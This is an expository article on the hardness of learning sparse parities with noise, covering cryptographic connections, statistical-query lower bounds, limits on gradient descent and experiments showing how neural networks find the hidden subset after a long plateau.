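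Cryptography gives a further reason to think noisy parities are hard to learn, because people have built systems that would be insecure if they were easy. In a simple scheme, two people share a secret set S. To send one bit, the sender draws random strings, computes their noisy parities and adds the message bit to every label. The receiver removes the parity of S from each label and takes the majority value as the message. To an eavesdropper who doesn't know S, the labels should look like coin flips.

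According to Chen and colleagues, cryptographic schemes based on noisy parity commonly use a noise rate of 1/√n, and some cryptographers conjecture that the problem remains hard even at (log² n)/n. Finding the secret is equivalent to decoding a random linear code, which coding theorists have studied for decades. These schemes mostly use dense secrets, so their security record provides little evidence about a three-bit parity on 100 bits, which enumeration solves at once, and only indirect evidence for the sparse conjecture.

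Nobody has proved the conjecture. A proof covering values of k that grow with n would show that P ≠ NP, meaning that some problems whose solutions are easy to check are hard to solve. We can quickly check a proposed S by counting how many labels it matches, so if P equalled NP, there would also be a fast way to find S.

Widely held beliefs of this kind can be wrong. In October 2026 an OpenAI model refuted the exponential time hypothesis (ETH), which held that deciding whether a logical formula can be satisfied takes exponential time in the worst case. *The Exponential Time Hypothesis is False* (Cook, 2026) reported the result to a general mathematical readership. Beretta had cited a lower bound of n^(Ω(k)) for learning juntas under arbitrary input distributions, but that bound assumes a form of ETH and so is no longer supported. The LSPN conjecture concerns uniformly random inputs and does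 not depend on ETH. The W[1]-hardness result for sparse solutions does not depend on it either, though ETH was one of the main reasons for thinking W[1]-hard problems difficult.

The refutation has no practical effect on running times. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that the new algorithm amounts to exhaustive search on every input with fewer than 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses. An algorithm that refuted the LSPN conjecture could be equally impractical.

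Learning with errors generalises noisy parity to larger number systems and underlies the lattice-based encryption standards designed to resist quantum computers. Martin (2026), in *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say*, covers four papers with results found by an Anthropic model. One describes a better quantum attack on two of those standards, but the attack would still need more operations than there are atoms in the universe. The other three support the security of such systems. *Fitting and Learning Basis-Restricted Propositional Formulas*, from September 2026, still lists as an open question whether noisy parity can be learned in polynomial time.

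### Why a fast algorithm would also learn juntas and DNF formulas

LSPN matters beyond parities because a fast algorithm for it would also give fast algorithms for several other learning problems with uniformly random inputs, as Vitaly Feldman, Parikshit Gopalan, Subhash Khot and Ashok Ponnuswami showed.

The reduction for juntas starts from the function's expansion into parities, which for Servedio's 3-junta was

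½·x₈₈₈ − ½·x₃₇₅ + ½·x₁·x₈₈₈ + ½·x₁·x₃₇₅

The function's label matches the parity x₁·x₈₈₈ on 75% of strings, so it looks like a 2-bit parity with a noise rate of 0.25. But the other three terms determine which strings mismatch, so the mismatches are not random. An algorithm for learning sparse parities with noise (LSPN) may depend on random noise, so the learner first has to remove those terms.

The learner can isolate one term by altering the examples. For each example, it tosses a coin and, on tails, flips both bit 1 and the label. A term that contains x₁ changes sign along with the label, so its correlation with the label stays the same. The correlation of a term without x₁ averages out to zero. The learner then tosses a second coin for each example and, on tails, flips bit 375 but not the label, which averages every term containing x₃₇₅ to zero. Only ½·x₁·x₈₈₈ is left. The altered data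 are exactly a noisy parity, with errors that are independent of the new inputs.

A real learner does not know which bits to flip, so it flips random sets of bits. Each step cancels about half of the terms. A k-junta has at most 2ᵏ terms, so after about k steps there is a reasonable chance that exactly one remains. The learner runs the LSPN algorithm on the result and repeats the process until it has found all the terms, which together reveal the relevant bits.

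The surviving term may be very weakly correlated with the label. For the AND of ten bits, the correlation with the parity of all ten is 1/512, so the parity matches the label on 50.1% of strings. An LSPN algorithm must tolerate 49.9% noise to work here, which rules out the low-noise methods.

DNF formulas are ORs of ANDs, such as "bits 1 and 5, or bits 2 and 9". A formula with 2ᵏ ANDs always has some correlation with a parity of about k bits. An LSPN algorithm could find that parity, which predicts the label slightly better than chance. Boosting, a standard technique, could then combine many such weak predictors into an accurate one. For a formula with n ANDs, k = log₂ n, so learning such formulas this way in polynomial time would require an LSPN algorithm that runs in polynomial time when k is around log n. The best known algorithm takes about n^(0.8 log n) time.

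Beretta proved that learning sparse parities from noisy labels is equivalent to learning junta distributions, a problem with no labels. In a junta distribution, the probability of a string depends on only k of its bits. A learner can turn noisy parity data into samples from such a distribution by discarding every string labeled −1 and ignoring the labels on the rest. The remaining strings have parity +1 on S more often than −1, so learning their distribution reveals S. Beretta also reduced learning junta distributions to learning noisy parities, so the two problems take equally long, up to factors polynomial in 2ᵏ and n, when the noise rate may be within 2^(−O(k)) of one half.

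### A different problem called sparse LPN

Learning parity with noise (LPN) is the general problem, in which the secret set may have any size. Sparse LPN, also known as noisy k-XOR, is a different problem from LSPN despite the similar name. Chen and colleagues study both LSPN and sparse LPN in one paper and use k with a different meaning in each.

| | LSPN | Sparse LPN, or noisy k-XOR |
|---|---|---|
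| Secret | k positions out of n | n bits, about half of them 1 |
| Each input | a random string, about half of its bits 1 | a string with exactly k 1s |
| What the learner must find | which positions count | the values of the secret bits |

In noisy k-XOR, each example consists of k positions in a secret bit string and the XOR of the bits there, which is wrong with some probability. The learner has to find the secret bits, whereas in LSPN it sees all the input bits and has to find which positions the label depends on.

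Noisy k-XOR becomes easier when inputs repeat, because repeats reveal information about the noise. With n = 100 and k = 3, there are only 161,700 possible inputs, so two of about 500 examples will probably have the same input. With about n^(k/2) examples, these repeats make the problem solvable in polynomial time. LSPN with n = 100 has 2¹⁰⁰ possible inputs, so repeats almost never occur.

Cryptographers use noisy k-XOR more than LSPN. *Near Optimal Algorithms for Noisy k-XOR under Low-Degree Heuristic* (Mao, 2026) lists public-key encryption, pseudorandom generators and secure computation among the problem's uses. One public-key scheme, by Benny Applebaum, Boaz Barak and Avi Wigderson, uses k = 3 and about n^1.4 examples. It tolerates a noise rate just below n^(−0.2), well above the n^(−0.5) that comparable schemes based on ordinary LPN tolerate.

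For this neighbouring problem, *A Short Note on Algorithms For The Noisy k-XOR Problem* (Bangachev, 2026) reduced the number of examples needed to detect a hidden secret in polynomial time. It extends a 2009 algorithm of Noga Alon and Uriel Feige, and AI found the connection to that algorithm. For k = 3 and a noise rate of n^(−0.8), the number falls from just over n^1.4 to just over n^1.2. The method depends on inputs with few 1s, so it does not carry over to LSPN.

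## Why gradient-based learners are provably slow

Unlike Gaussian elimination, a gradient-based learner works with averages over many examples, and an average contains very little information about S. The standard argument that such learners must be slow has four steps:

1. Any two different parities are uncorrelated over random inputs.
2. A single average can therefore depend noticeably on only a few of the possible subsets.
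3. A learner that sees only averages needs a great many of them to test every subset.
4. A gradient is a collection of such averages, so the same limit applies to gradient descent.

The first three steps have been proven. Whether gradients are averages of this kind depends on the batch size, the numerical precision and the network, and there are proven exceptions.

### Learning from averages alone

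Michael Kearns set out the statistical query (SQ) model in 1998. An SQ learner never sees an individual example. It picks a function φ(x, y) of a string and its label, with values between −1 and +1, and receives the average of φ over random examples, accurate to within a tolerance τ (tau). With E for the average, the answer v only has to satisfy

|v − E[φ(x, y)]| ≤ τ

The learner may choose each query based on earlier answers and compute for as long as it likes between queries. Theorists count only the number of queries it makes.

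The query y·x₁, for example, averages 0 for every S with two or more positions, so the learner learns nothing from it. The query y·x₁·x₂·x₃ averages 1 if S = {1, 2, 3} and 0 for every other subset, so it tests exactly one candidate. Some queries can test several subsets at once, but there is a strict limit on how many.

### Why one query can test only a few subsets

The proof uses the expansion of a function into parities:

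1. The label y is +1 or −1, so any query can be split into φ(x, y) = a(x) + y·b(x). Here a(x) is the average of φ(x, +1) and φ(x, −1), and b(x) is half their difference. Both lie between −1 and +1.
2. The average of a(x) is the same for every S. All the information about S is in the average of y·b(x), which is the correlation between b and the parity χ_S.
3. In the expansion of b, the weights are its correlations with the parities. The average of b(x)² is the sum of the squared weights, because the product of two different parities averages zero.
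4. Since b(x)² is never more than 1, the squared correlations add up to at most 1. So b can have a correlation of size τ or more with at most 1/τ² parities.

The majority vote of three bits reaches this limit. In the ±1 notation it equals

½·x₁ + ½·x₂ + ½·x₃ − ½·x₁·x₂·x₃

The function has a correlation of size ½ with each of four parities, and the squares of these correlations add up to 1. A query built from it tests four subsets at once, but its correlation with each is only half as large as that of a query about a single subset, so the answer has to be more accurate. Only one of the four subsets has three positions, so this query is a poor choice for a learner who knows that k = 3.

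The SQ dimension extends this reasoning to other classes of functions. A common definition, given in *Poly-time universality and limitations of deep learning* (Abbe and Sandon, 2020), is the largest number d for which the class contains d functions whose pairwise correlations are all at most 1/d³ in absolute value. Different parities have correlation 0, so the SQ dimension is the number of parities in the class, which is N = (n choose k) for parities with k relevant bits and 2ⁿ for parities of any size.

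### How many queries the learner needs

The answers come from an imaginary source called an oracle, and the bound assumes the least helpful oracle that the rules allow. This oracle returns the average of a(x), which does not depend on S, whenever that answer is valid. It is valid for all but at most 1/τ² subsets S, those for which the query's true value differs from this average by more than τ.

Each answer therefore eliminates at most 1/τ² candidates, and T queries eliminate at most T/τ². The learner needs about τ²·N queries to identify S among N subsets. Barak and colleagues write the same bound as T/τ² ≥ Ω(nᵏ).

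Random guessing hardly helps. If S is chosen at random, a learner that makes T queries finds it with probability at most (T/τ² + 1)/N. Aiming only to beat chance doesn't help much either, because the learner's final predictor is itself a function with values of ±1, so it can have a correlation of τ or more with at most 1/τ² parities.

| | n = 20, k = 3 | n = 100, k = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Possible subsets | 1,140 | 1.7 × 10¹³ |
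| Tolerance τ | 0.1 | 0.001 |
| Most subsets one query can test | 100 | 1 million |
| Queries needed | about 11 | about 17 million |

In the larger case, a learner that made a million queries would find S less than 6% of the time. In the smaller case, the bound is almost useless because any practical learner computes far more than 11 averages.

An average over m random examples is typically off by about 1/√m, so a tolerance of 0.001 corresponds to about a million examples per query. Seventeen million queries of a million examples each come to 17 trillion examples, which is the number of subsets. The total is the same at any tolerance, because the number of examples a query needs grows in proportion to the number of subsets it can test. This estimate is rough, since sampling errors are random and not chosen to mislead the learner, but it is far more than the 54 examples that are enough to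 determine S.

### Treating a gradient as a set of queries

The derivative of a network's error on one example with respect to one parameter is a function of the string and the label. The gradient averages this function over a batch for each parameter. If the function's values lie between −1 and +1, each average is the answer to a statistical query, with some sampling error, and each training step of a network with P parameters uses P queries.

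*On the Power of Differentiable Learning versus PAC and SQ Learning* (Abbe, Kamath and colleagues, 2021) enforces the range by clipping derivatives, replacing any above 1 with 1 and any below −1 with −1. Without a fixed range, a network's gradients could be so large that the tolerance would be negligible by comparison.

Counting queries gives only a weak bound on the number of training steps. An MLP with 1,000 neurons and 100 input bits has 100,000 first-layer weights, so it makes the required 17 million queries in about 170 steps. With 20 input bits it has 20,000 such weights and passes the required 11 queries in its first step. Real training takes much longer because the derivatives aren't arranged so that each tests a different group of subsets. To prove that training needs more steps, theorists have to analyze the gradient as a whole.

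### How little the gradient depends on the target

In *Failures of Gradient-Based Deep Learning* (2017), Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and Shammah fix a network's parameters and ask how much the gradient would change if the hidden rule were different. If the gradient hardly changes, following it cannot lead towards the right rule.

For the squared error ½(p(x) − h(x))², where p is the network's output and h the target, the argument is short:

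1. The derivative with respect to one parameter is the average of (p(x) − h(x))·g(x), where g(x) is the derivative of the output.
2. Only the average of h(x)·g(x) depends on the target, and that is the correlation between g and h.
3. The targets are mutually uncorrelated, so the squares of these correlations, added over all N targets, come to at most the average of g(x)².
4. The average over the targets is therefore at most 1/N of that amount. Adding up all the parameters gives

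variance of the gradient ≤ G² / N

G² is an upper limit on the average squared length of the gradient of the model's output. The variance is over possible targets, not over batches of examples. The theorem holds for any differentiable model, however large or deep, and also for common classification losses.

With n = 20 and k = 3, the gradient typically differs between targets by at most G/34, or about 3% of G. With n = 100 and k = 10, the limit is about one 4.2-millionth of G. A gradient estimated from a batch of B examples has a sampling error of very roughly G/√B. For the difference to stand out in a single step, the batch would need about as many examples as there are subsets, which is around 1,000 in the small case and 17 trillion in the large one. Smaller batches can also work over many steps, but they need about the same number of examples in total.

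Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues also trained networks with one hidden layer of 10n ReLU neurons on random parities over n-bit strings, where each bit was relevant with probability one half. The accuracy the networks reached in a fixed number of steps fell as n rose, and at around n = 30 they did no better than chance in a reasonable time. A 30-bit string has about a billion subsets of bits, so the gradient varies by at most one part in 33,000. These parities were dense, and networks do learn three-bit parities on 30-bit strings, where there are only 4,060 possible subsets.

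A small variance does not by itself prove that training fails, because in exact arithmetic a learner could amplify even a tiny difference between gradients. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues note that a formal proof needs an oracle that returns each gradient with an arbitrary error, though this error can be much smaller than machine precision.

### Comparing parity labels with random labels

In *Provable limitations of deep learning*, Abbe and Sandon (2018) replaced the arbitrary error with random noise. They also replaced the SQ dimension, which can be a misleading measure of how hard a typical target is to learn. For example, a class might contain all the parities and a far larger number of functions that nearly always equal the first bit. Its SQ dimension is huge, but a function picked at random from it is almost certainly easy to learn.

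Cross-predictability depends on how the target is drawn. It is the average squared correlation between two independently drawn targets. Two random subsets of size k coincide with probability 1/N, and otherwise their parities are uncorrelated, so the cross-predictability is exactly 1/N.

The proof compares two training runs:

1. In one run the labels come from a random parity. In the other they are coin flips, so no learner can do better than 50%.
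2. The average gradients in the two runs differ only slightly, because of the low cross-predictability.
3. Each step adds a little Gaussian noise to every weight. This hides the difference, so the two runs produce nearly the same distribution of weights.
4. The small differences that remain add up over the steps. The accuracy on the parity can exceed 50% by no more than their total.

The 2020 version, which allows for batches of m examples, gives

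accuracy ≤ ½ + (J/σ)·(1/m + 1/N)^¼

Here σ is the standard deviation of the noise, and J is the sum of the sizes of the steps in the run with random labels, excluding the noise. Abbe and Sandon call J the junk flow.

For n = 100 and k = 10, with exact gradients, the last factor is about 1/2,040, so the theorem limits accuracy to below 60% if J is less than about 200σ. With batches of 1,000 examples, the factor is 0.18, and the same limit requires J to be less than 0.56σ. With batches of one example, the factor is at least 1 and the theorem gives no limit. For parities, a sharper version replaces the fourth root with a square root, which extends the range considerably.

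The theorem is most useful for long strings. Suppose the network's size, the number of steps, the step size, the range of the derivatives and 1/σ are all at most polynomial in n. Then gradient descent with full averages can learn a random k-bit parity if and only if k stays bounded as n grows. For a fixed k, a network can have a first-layer unit for every possible subset. For n = 100 and k = 3, that is 161,700 units, which is a lot, but the number is still polynomial in n. Sparse parity is hard because the computation needed rises quickly with k, but no theorem shows that three-bit parities are infeasible to learn.

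If the subset may have any size, very little noise is enough to make training fail. Abbe and Sandon proved that, for large enough n, a network of polynomial size fails even if it trains for nearly 2^(n/10) steps and the noise has a variance of only 2^(−n/10). For n = 1,000, that is about 10³⁰ steps. The noise affects the weights, not the labels. Noise this small in the labels would flip none of them, so elimination would still work.

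### A bound for rounded gradients

Computers store numbers with limited precision, and Singhal and colleagues use this in place of added noise. Their version of SGD changes one parameter at each step. It draws a fresh batch, rounds the derivative from each example to b bits and averages the results. To reach an error of at most 25%, with probability at least 5/6 for every possible subset, it needs a number of fresh examples of the order of

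√N / 2ᵇ

The table gives this quantity for several cases. The theorem leaves out a constant factor, so these are not exact minimums.

| Bits per derivative | n = 20, k = 3 | n = 100, k = 10 | n = 1,000, k = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17 | 2.1 million | 2.6 × 10¹¹ |
| 8 | below 1 | 16,000 | 2 billion |
| 16 | below 1 | 63 | 7.8 million |
| 32 | below 1 | below 1 | 119 |

At the common precision of 32 bits, the bound for the hardest of these cases is close to the 88 examples that enumeration needs. For n = 100 and k = 10, it is vacuous. The bound is also much weaker than the N examples of the rough calculation above, because the proof loses a square root when it converts rounded derivatives into statistical queries.

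Ordinary SGD updates every parameter at each step, so it gets far more information about each example than one rounded number. The theorem therefore applies only to a restricted form of SGD, which it proves needs many examples when k is large and precision is low. Singhal and colleagues trained a small language model at n = 20 and k = 10, and it stayed at chance. The theorem doesn't explain that result, because √N is only 430 there and the model had 100,000 examples.

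### Networks that escape the bound

All of these lower bounds depend on something that obscures individual examples, such as averaging, noise or rounding. If a step uses just one example, the gradient can reveal it completely, because the derivative for a weight attached to input i is proportional to xᵢ, so the n derivatives together contain the whole string.

Abbe and Sandon used this in 2020 to prove that SGD with single examples can learn anything that any efficient algorithm can learn from random examples. They designed a network that works like a computer:

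1. Some weights serve as memory. The network's structure makes each gradient step change chosen weights by controlled amounts, so training writes to the memory.
2. Other parts of the network act as logic circuits. They read the memory and compute the next step of an algorithm, and their own weights stay unchanged.
3. The following gradient steps write the results back.

For parities, the algorithm can be Gaussian elimination. The starting weights do not depend on S, and the network's size and number of steps are polynomial in n. A correct prediction produces no gradient, so the network would learn only from the examples it gets wrong. In the general case, Abbe and Sandon correct for this with extra random bits. Parities do not need these bits, because the network can learn from the examples labelled 1 alone.

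The construction also tolerates a little noise in each weight, provided the noise shrinks polynomially with n. According to Abbe and Sandon, this is enough to make gradient descent on full averages fail.

Larger batches make it harder to recover an example, but they don't prevent it if the gradient is precise enough. When a batch contains b examples, the average of a 0/1 quantity is always a multiple of 1/b. A gradient recorded more finely than that preserves the exact count. Abbe and colleagues gave a procedure that recovers one complete random example from the averages of many separate batches. Using ρ (rho) for the spacing between the values that a gradient can take, they proved two results:

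- If b·ρ is less than 1/8, SGD on a suitable network can imitate any learner that uses random examples.
- If b is much larger than log(n)/ρ², SGD is no more powerful than statistical queries.

With 8 bits of precision, ρ is 1/256. SGD with batches of fewer than 32 examples can imitate any learner, and the SQ limit applies only when batches are much larger than about 300,000 (for n = 100). Neither theorem covers the sizes in between. With 24 bits of precision, SGD can imitate any learner even with batches of two million examples. Full-batch training on m stored examples follows the same pattern, and can imitate any learner that uses those examples if ρ is below 1/(8m).

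No architecture can learn parity by gradient descent in polynomial time if the subset is random and may have any size, and if the learner receives only averages with enough noise or rounding. Popular accounts sometimes wrongly omit these conditions and apply the claim to any batch size and starting weights. If the subset has a small fixed size k, learning takes polynomial time.

The exceptions have little practical use, since anyone able to build such a network could run Gaussian elimination directly. They matter for the theory because ordinary training often uses small batches and fairly precise gradients, so the SQ bound doesn't strictly apply to it. A proof that ordinary training fails has to use some other property of ordinary networks or their training.

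Abbe and Sandon found two conditions under which SGD with single examples fails on random parities. It fails if the starting weights and each step include enough noise, although making it fail takes much more noise than making training on full averages fail. It also fails if the number of weights changed per step grows more slowly than n/log n, with each weight stored in about log n bits. An example contains n bits, so such a step cannot store a whole example. Their special network needs to change only about n weights per step.

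### When the hidden subset is fixed

The SQ bound shows that every learner fails on some subsets, but it doesn't identify them. Shoshani and Shamir (2025), in *Hardness of Learning Fixed Parities with Neural Networks*, describe this as one of the bound's two weaknesses. The other is its assumption that errors in the query answers may be adversarial.

For sparse parities, symmetry largely solves the problem. If an MLP's starting weights are drawn independently from one distribution, renumbering the input bits turns any subset of size k into any other without changing the chance of success. An MLP that fails on a random k-bit subset therefore fails just as often on {1, 2, 3, …, k}.

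The random-target argument gives no bound for full parity, where N = 1. Yet full parity can be hard to learn in practice. In 2018 Abbe and Sandon trained a network with three hidden layers on 1,000 images, each a 13-by-13 grid of randomly black or white squares. The label was the parity of the number of black squares. The network learned the training images but did no better than guessing on new ones.

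No theorem can show that a fixed parity is hard for every learner, because a program that always outputs that parity succeeds at once. A network's architecture can also build in much of the solution. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues point out that an LSTM, a network that reads its input one item at a time and keeps a running memory, can solve full parity. Any proof that a fixed parity is hard therefore has to specify the kind of network and how training starts.

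Shoshani and Shamir analyze a network with one hidden layer of ReLU neurons and normally distributed starting weights, trained by gradient descent on the exact average loss with Gaussian noise added at each step. The loss is minus the average product of the output and the label, so it is 0 for a network whose output is uncorrelated with the label and −1 for one that computes the parity exactly. A network with k + 1 neurons can reach −1, so any failure is due to training.

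In this setting, a neuron's gradient depends on the correlation between the parity and a weighted majority vote, which is 1 when the weighted sum of the bits is positive and 0 otherwise. Shoshani and Shamir proved that, for normally distributed weights, the average squared correlation is below 6·e^(−k/4). For k = 100, that is less than one ten-billionth. The gradient is then so small that the added noise dominates, so the weights move almost at random and are very unlikely to reach one of the rare regions where the gradient is large.

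Those regions exist. If all the weights have the same size, the correlation with full parity can reach about 1/√n. This fits the finding by Abbe, Cornacchia and colleagues that starting weights of +1 and −1 make full parity learnable.

The theorem guarantees that, with high probability, the loss stays within e^(−k/18) of zero, but only when k, the number of relevant bits, is large. It requires k to be at least 72 times a logarithm that grows with the network's width, the string length, the noise and the number of steps. For 1,000 neurons, 2,000-bit strings, 10,000 steps and noise of standard deviation 0.01, k must be at least about 1,160. Other settings can lower this minimum, but with 10,000 steps the stated probability of failure is positive only if k is more than about 165. The theorem therefore gives no information about the 3-bit and 10-bit parities used in most experiments.

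Shoshani and Shamir proved a similar result for the squared error, but only for a network with a single neuron. With more neurons, the squared error makes the weights interact, so the proof no longer works. They also leave open the case of SGD on individual examples, because their method requires noise that is the same in all directions, while SGD's noise varies with direction and depends on the current weights.

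### Which learners each theorem covers

In the table, N is the number of subsets of size k. All the lower bounds assume that the learner receives only the final label, not the partial parities.

| Result | Learner | Target | Precision or noise | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQ bound | Any learner that uses only averages | Unknown subset of size k | Answers may be off by up to τ, in the worst way | About τ²·N queries needed |
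| Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues | Any differentiable model, with its parameters held fixed | Average over N uncorrelated targets | Exact gradient | Gradient variance at most G²/N; not a proof of failure |
| Abbe and Sandon, lower bound | Any polynomial-size network, large batches | Random subset of size k | Gaussian noise on the weights | No better than chance in polynomial time if k grows with n |
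| Singhal and colleagues | SGD that changes one parameter per step | Every subset of size k | b bits per derivative | About √N / 2ᵇ fresh examples needed |
| Shoshani and Shamir | One hidden ReLU layer, normally distributed start, exact averages | Any fixed subset, if k is large | Gaussian noise on the weights | Loss stays within e^(−k/18) of zero |
| Abbe and Sandon, exception | SGD with single examples, special network | Any parity | Tolerates a little noise | Learns in polynomial time |
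| Abbe and colleagues, exception | SGD with batches of b, special network | Any parity | Spacing ρ below 1/(8b) | Learns in polynomial time |

None of these lower bounds covers the most common experiment, in which an ordinary network with random starting weights learns a sparse parity by small-batch SGD at normal precision, without added noise. Shoshani and Shamir conjecture that parities are hard for gradient methods across a very broad class of architectures, but nobody has yet identified that class. In experiments on ordinary networks, Barak and colleagues found that the number of training steps grows roughly as n raised to a multiple of k, even with batches of a single example.

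## How networks find the hidden subset while the error stays flat

Barak and colleagues trained their networks online, meaning that every step used a fresh batch of random examples. A network trained this way has no fixed dataset to memorise. The researchers used strings of 10, 20 and 30 bits with 2, 3 or 4 relevant bits, and tried fifteen kinds of network:

- Six were two-layer perceptrons with 10, 100 or 1,000 neurons. Their neurons applied either the ReLU or the kth power to the weighted sum.
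- Eight had a single neuron whose nonlinear function rises and falls repeatedly, like a sine wave, so that one neuron can compute a parity.
- One, which they call a PolyNet, multiplies k weighted sums of the input bits.

They also varied the batch size from 1 to 1,024, and used three distributions of starting weights and three measures of error. For every combination, at least 5 of 25 runs reached 100% accuracy on 8,192 test strings within 100,000 steps, with at least one of the four step sizes tried.

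This is a lenient test, since 20 of the 25 runs can fail and only the best step size counts. But with large enough batches, training was very reliable even at n = 30. Two other designs, a perceptron with only k neurons and a transformer, needed batches of at least 16. The transformer also needed Adam, a variant of SGD that adjusts the step size for each parameter, since it learned only a few small cases with plain SGD.

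The number of steps stayed below c·n^(αk), where c and α are small constants that depend on the network. If α were 1, doubling the length of the strings would multiply the steps by 4 for k = 2 and by 16 for k = 4.

### A long plateau, then a sudden drop

In almost all of these networks, accuracy stayed near 50% and the error barely moved for most of the run. The error then fell to zero within a small fraction of the total time. In some perceptrons it fell in several stages, because different neurons learned the relevant bits at different times.

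*Egalitarian Gradient Descent* (2025) reports long plateaus on larger problems too, with (n, k) = (400, 2), (100, 3) and (50, 4). It used ordinary two-layer ReLU networks trained on a fixed sample.

The perceptrons with 100 or 1,000 neurons that apply the kth power were an exception. Their error fell steadily from the start, and fell faster with more neurons and larger batches. Barak and colleagues found that ReLU networks had plateaus at every batch size, and they don't explain the difference.

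### Is training a random search?

Barak and colleagues give several reasons to reject the idea that the network wanders at random until it happens to find S. A flat error curve followed by sudden success suggests such a search, and the total time alone does not rule it out, because guessing subsets at random would also take about nᵏ guesses.

A random search is as likely to succeed on its first guess as on any later one, so about 7% of such searches, or some 67,000 in a million, would finish in less than a tenth of the median time. None of the million training runs in the experiment finished far ahead of the median.

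**The starting weights affect training time more than the data does.** Training times were similar across runs that began with the same weights but drew different examples, and varied widely across runs with different starting weights. If training were a search driven by the randomness of the batches, the data would matter more.

The measured training times grew with k and were far shorter than a random walk through the possible weights would need. The starting weights do not favour rules with few relevant bits, so such a walk would come close to a solution with a probability that shrinks exponentially in n, whatever the value of k.

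The number of steps grew as a higher power of the string length n on longer strings than on short ones. If the network were guessing subsets, the power would stay the same.

Wider networks also gave little speed-up. In tests with k = 3 and up to three million neurons, the time to find S levelled off as width increased. If each neuron had searched independently, a thousand times as many neurons would have found S about a thousand times sooner.

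A perceptron with 100 neurons learned a parity with k = 3 on 50-bit strings even when 49% of the labels were wrong. Wrong labels would ruin Gaussian elimination, so the networks also aren't carrying out a hidden form of it. At that noise level, the correlation between the given and true labels is only 0.02. Every average the network relies on shrinks by a factor of 50, so it needs about 2,500 times as many examples to measure one equally well.

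### The signal in the first gradient

Barak and colleagues propose that the first gradient already reveals the hidden subset S, because its entries for the relevant bits differ slightly from those for the irrelevant bits. This happens even with a single ReLU neuron, although it cannot compute a parity.

Let A(x) be 1 when the neuron is active (its weighted sum is positive) and 0 otherwise. The error measure is minus the label times the output, so it is lower when the two agree in sign.

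1. For one example, the derivative of the error with respect to the weight wᵢ is −y·xᵢ·A(x). The gradient for wᵢ is the average of this over all strings.
2. The label y is the product of the k relevant bits. If bit i is relevant, multiplying by xᵢ removes it from the product, because xᵢ·xᵢ = 1. So y·xᵢ is a parity of k − 1 bits.
3. If bit i is irrelevant, multiplying by xᵢ adds it to the product, so y·xᵢ is a parity of k + 1 bits.
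4. The gradient is therefore minus the correlation between A and a parity. That parity has k − 1 bits for a relevant position and k + 1 bits for an irrelevant one.

These correlations are A's Fourier coefficients, the weights when A is written as a weighted sum of parities. A has a Fourier gap of size γ (gamma) at S if, ignoring signs, every coefficient for S with one position removed exceeds every coefficient for S with one position added by at least γ.

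If all the starting weights are 1, the neuron is active when most of the bits are +1, so A is a majority vote. For n = 5 and S = {1, 2}, we can calculate the gradient by counting strings by hand. Of the 32 strings, 16 have a majority of +1s.

- For bit 1, y·x₁ = x₂. In the 16 active strings, x₂ is +1 eleven times and −1 five times, so the correlation is (11 − 5)/32 = 0.1875. Bit 2 gives the same value.
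- For bit 3, y·x₃ = x₁·x₂·x₃. This product is +1 in seven of the active strings and −1 in nine, so the correlation is (7 − 9)/32 = −0.0625. Bits 4 and 5 give the same value.

One step of size 1 raises the weights of the two relevant bits from 1 to 1.1875 and lowers the other three weights to 0.9375. The weights now distinguish the relevant bits from the others, but the network still cannot predict the label.

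This is consistent with the rule that a partly correct guess does no better than chance, because that rule applies to single parities and a majority vote combines parities of many sizes. For odd n, its expansion includes every parity with an odd number of bits. A parity's weight shrinks as its number of bits grows towards about n/2, then rises again. When S is small, the relevant bits therefore have the larger gradients.

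### How many examples make the gap visible

For a majority vote with k even and n odd, the gradient on a relevant bit is (n − k)/(k − 1) times as large as on an irrelevant one. But both gradients are small, and the gap between them shrinks roughly as n^(−(k−1)/2).

Each example contributes +1, −1 or 0 to the average, so with B examples the typical sampling error is about 0.7/√B. The last column of the table gives the number of examples at which half the gap is four times this error. With that many examples, the k largest entries of the gradient almost certainly correspond to the relevant bits.

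| n | k | Gradient on a relevant bit | Gradient on an irrelevant bit | Examples needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2 | 0.19 | 0.063 | 2,000 |
| 21 | 2 | 0.088 | 0.0046 | 4,600 |
| 101 | 2 | 0.040 | 0.00040 | 21,000 |
| 21 | 4 | 0.0046 | 0.00082 | 2.2 million |
| 101 | 4 | 0.00040 | 0.000012 | 210 million |

The number of examples required to identify S from one neuron's first gradient grows roughly as n^(k−1). In the last row, this takes 210 million examples, although the counting argument shows that 32 are enough to determine S.

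If each starting weight is randomly +1 or −1, the gradients have the same sizes and only their signs differ. So every neuron in such a network has the same gap, whichever subset is hidden.

A plain majority vote is uncorrelated with parities of an even number of bits. When k is odd, k − 1 and k + 1 are both even, so the gradient is zero for every bit. Barak and colleagues report that some of their networks failed for odd k until they added a bias, a constant that shifts the point at which a neuron becomes active. For n = 20 and k = 3, a neuron biased to be active only when at most seven bits are −1 has a gradient of 0.0126 on relevant bits and 0.0012 on irrelevant ones.

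Deeper networks can succeed even when a layer would get no signal if trained alone. If each neuron squares its weighted sum, the derivative contains only single bits and a constant, which are uncorrelated with the parities in steps 2 and 3 once k is 3 or more. A first layer trained alone therefore learns nothing. In experiments that trained three such layers together, the later layers supplied the missing factors, and all ten runs at each setting learned parities of up to four bits within 20,000 training steps.

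### A proof for two-layer networks

Barak and colleagues prove that SGD can learn sparse parities with a two-layer ReLU network of about 2ᵏ·k neurons. The number of neurons does not depend on the length of the strings. Training has two stages:

1. The first step uses a batch of about nᵏ examples, and it replaces the starting weights with a multiple of the gradient. The relevant weights all end up at about the same size in suitable neurons, and the irrelevant ones are much smaller.
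2. The first layer then stays fixed, and SGD trains only the output weights. This is a convex problem, which has no false minimum where training could get stuck.

The second stage works because a parity depends only on how many of the relevant bits are −1. Neurons that add up the relevant bits and have different thresholds can together produce an output that alternates as this count increases. Each neuron has only about a 1 in 2^(k−1) chance of having a suitable pattern of starting signs, so the network needs many neurons.

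The theorem assumes that k is even, n is odd, the starting weights are +1 or −1, and the step sizes follow a special schedule. It also requires n to be large compared with k⁴. With the constants in the proof, the strings must be at least about 690,000 bits long even for k = 2. The theorem supports the proposed mechanism but does not cover the experiments on strings of 10 to 30 bits.

### A network simple enough to follow exactly

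The second theorem covers any batch size, but only for an idealised version of the PolyNet. This network divides the positions into k equal blocks, computes one weighted sum per block, and multiplies the k sums. S must have exactly one position in each block, which is true of about 22% of three-position subsets when k = 3 and the strings are long.

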